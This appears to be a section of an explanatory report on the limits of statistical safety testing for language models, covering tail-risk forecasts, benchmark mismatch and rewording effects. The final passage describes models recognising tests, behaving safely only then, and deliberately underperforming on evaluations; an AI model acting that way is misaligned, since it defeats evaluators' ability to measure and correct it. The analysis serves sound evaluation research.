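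The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the other method. The researchers' forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If these figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

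Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful output, because estimating the probability of any harmful response takes many samples. Importance sampling could reduce the number needed. Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches on 7,725 reworded prompts. They used 30% of the prompts to forecast the risk of the rest, and report that the forecasts were accurate. But the prompts were 25 versions of each of 309 originals, so a random split puts versions of almost every original in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings, but doesn't show whether it can do so for new kinds of request.

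Extrapolation replaces a prior on the failure rate with an assumption about the shape of the tail. The evaluator can check that assumption only within the range of the data. Jones and colleagues give no intervals for their forecasts and extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. A safety case that relies on such a forecast for a billion queries would need a large margin for error.

### Inputs and behaviour that the tests miss

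A limit from clean tests applies only to inputs like the tested ones. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests never include. After 520 clean tests, the failure rate in deployment could still be as high as 1% + 99% × 0.574%, or about 1.6%. Unlimited further tests of the same kind would reduce this only to 1%.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The average textual similarity was about 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks, and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks, which matter more for catastrophic risks.

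Even small differences in wording can change how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one example, it was below one in a million for the original request and 19% for the riskiest rewording. A million runs of the original without a harmful response would have given an accurate limit for that exact wording, but a very misleading impression of the risk from the request in other wordings.

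Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to real queries after release, which would reduce the mismatch. But users and attackers may still change what they ask, and this monitoring begins only once people are exposed to the model.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Kaur cites research from 2025 showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. Suppose a model recognises a share d of the tests and never fails those, but fails other runs at its deployment rate f. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − d) × f, so 520 clean tests imply an upper limit on f of

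0.574% / (1 − d).

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the limit rises to 5.7%. If it recognises all of them, there is no limit. Putting a prior on d doesn't solve the problem, because a model that never fails and a dangerous model that recognises every test are both certain to produce a clean result. The posterior odds between them equal the prior odds, however many tests the evaluator runs.
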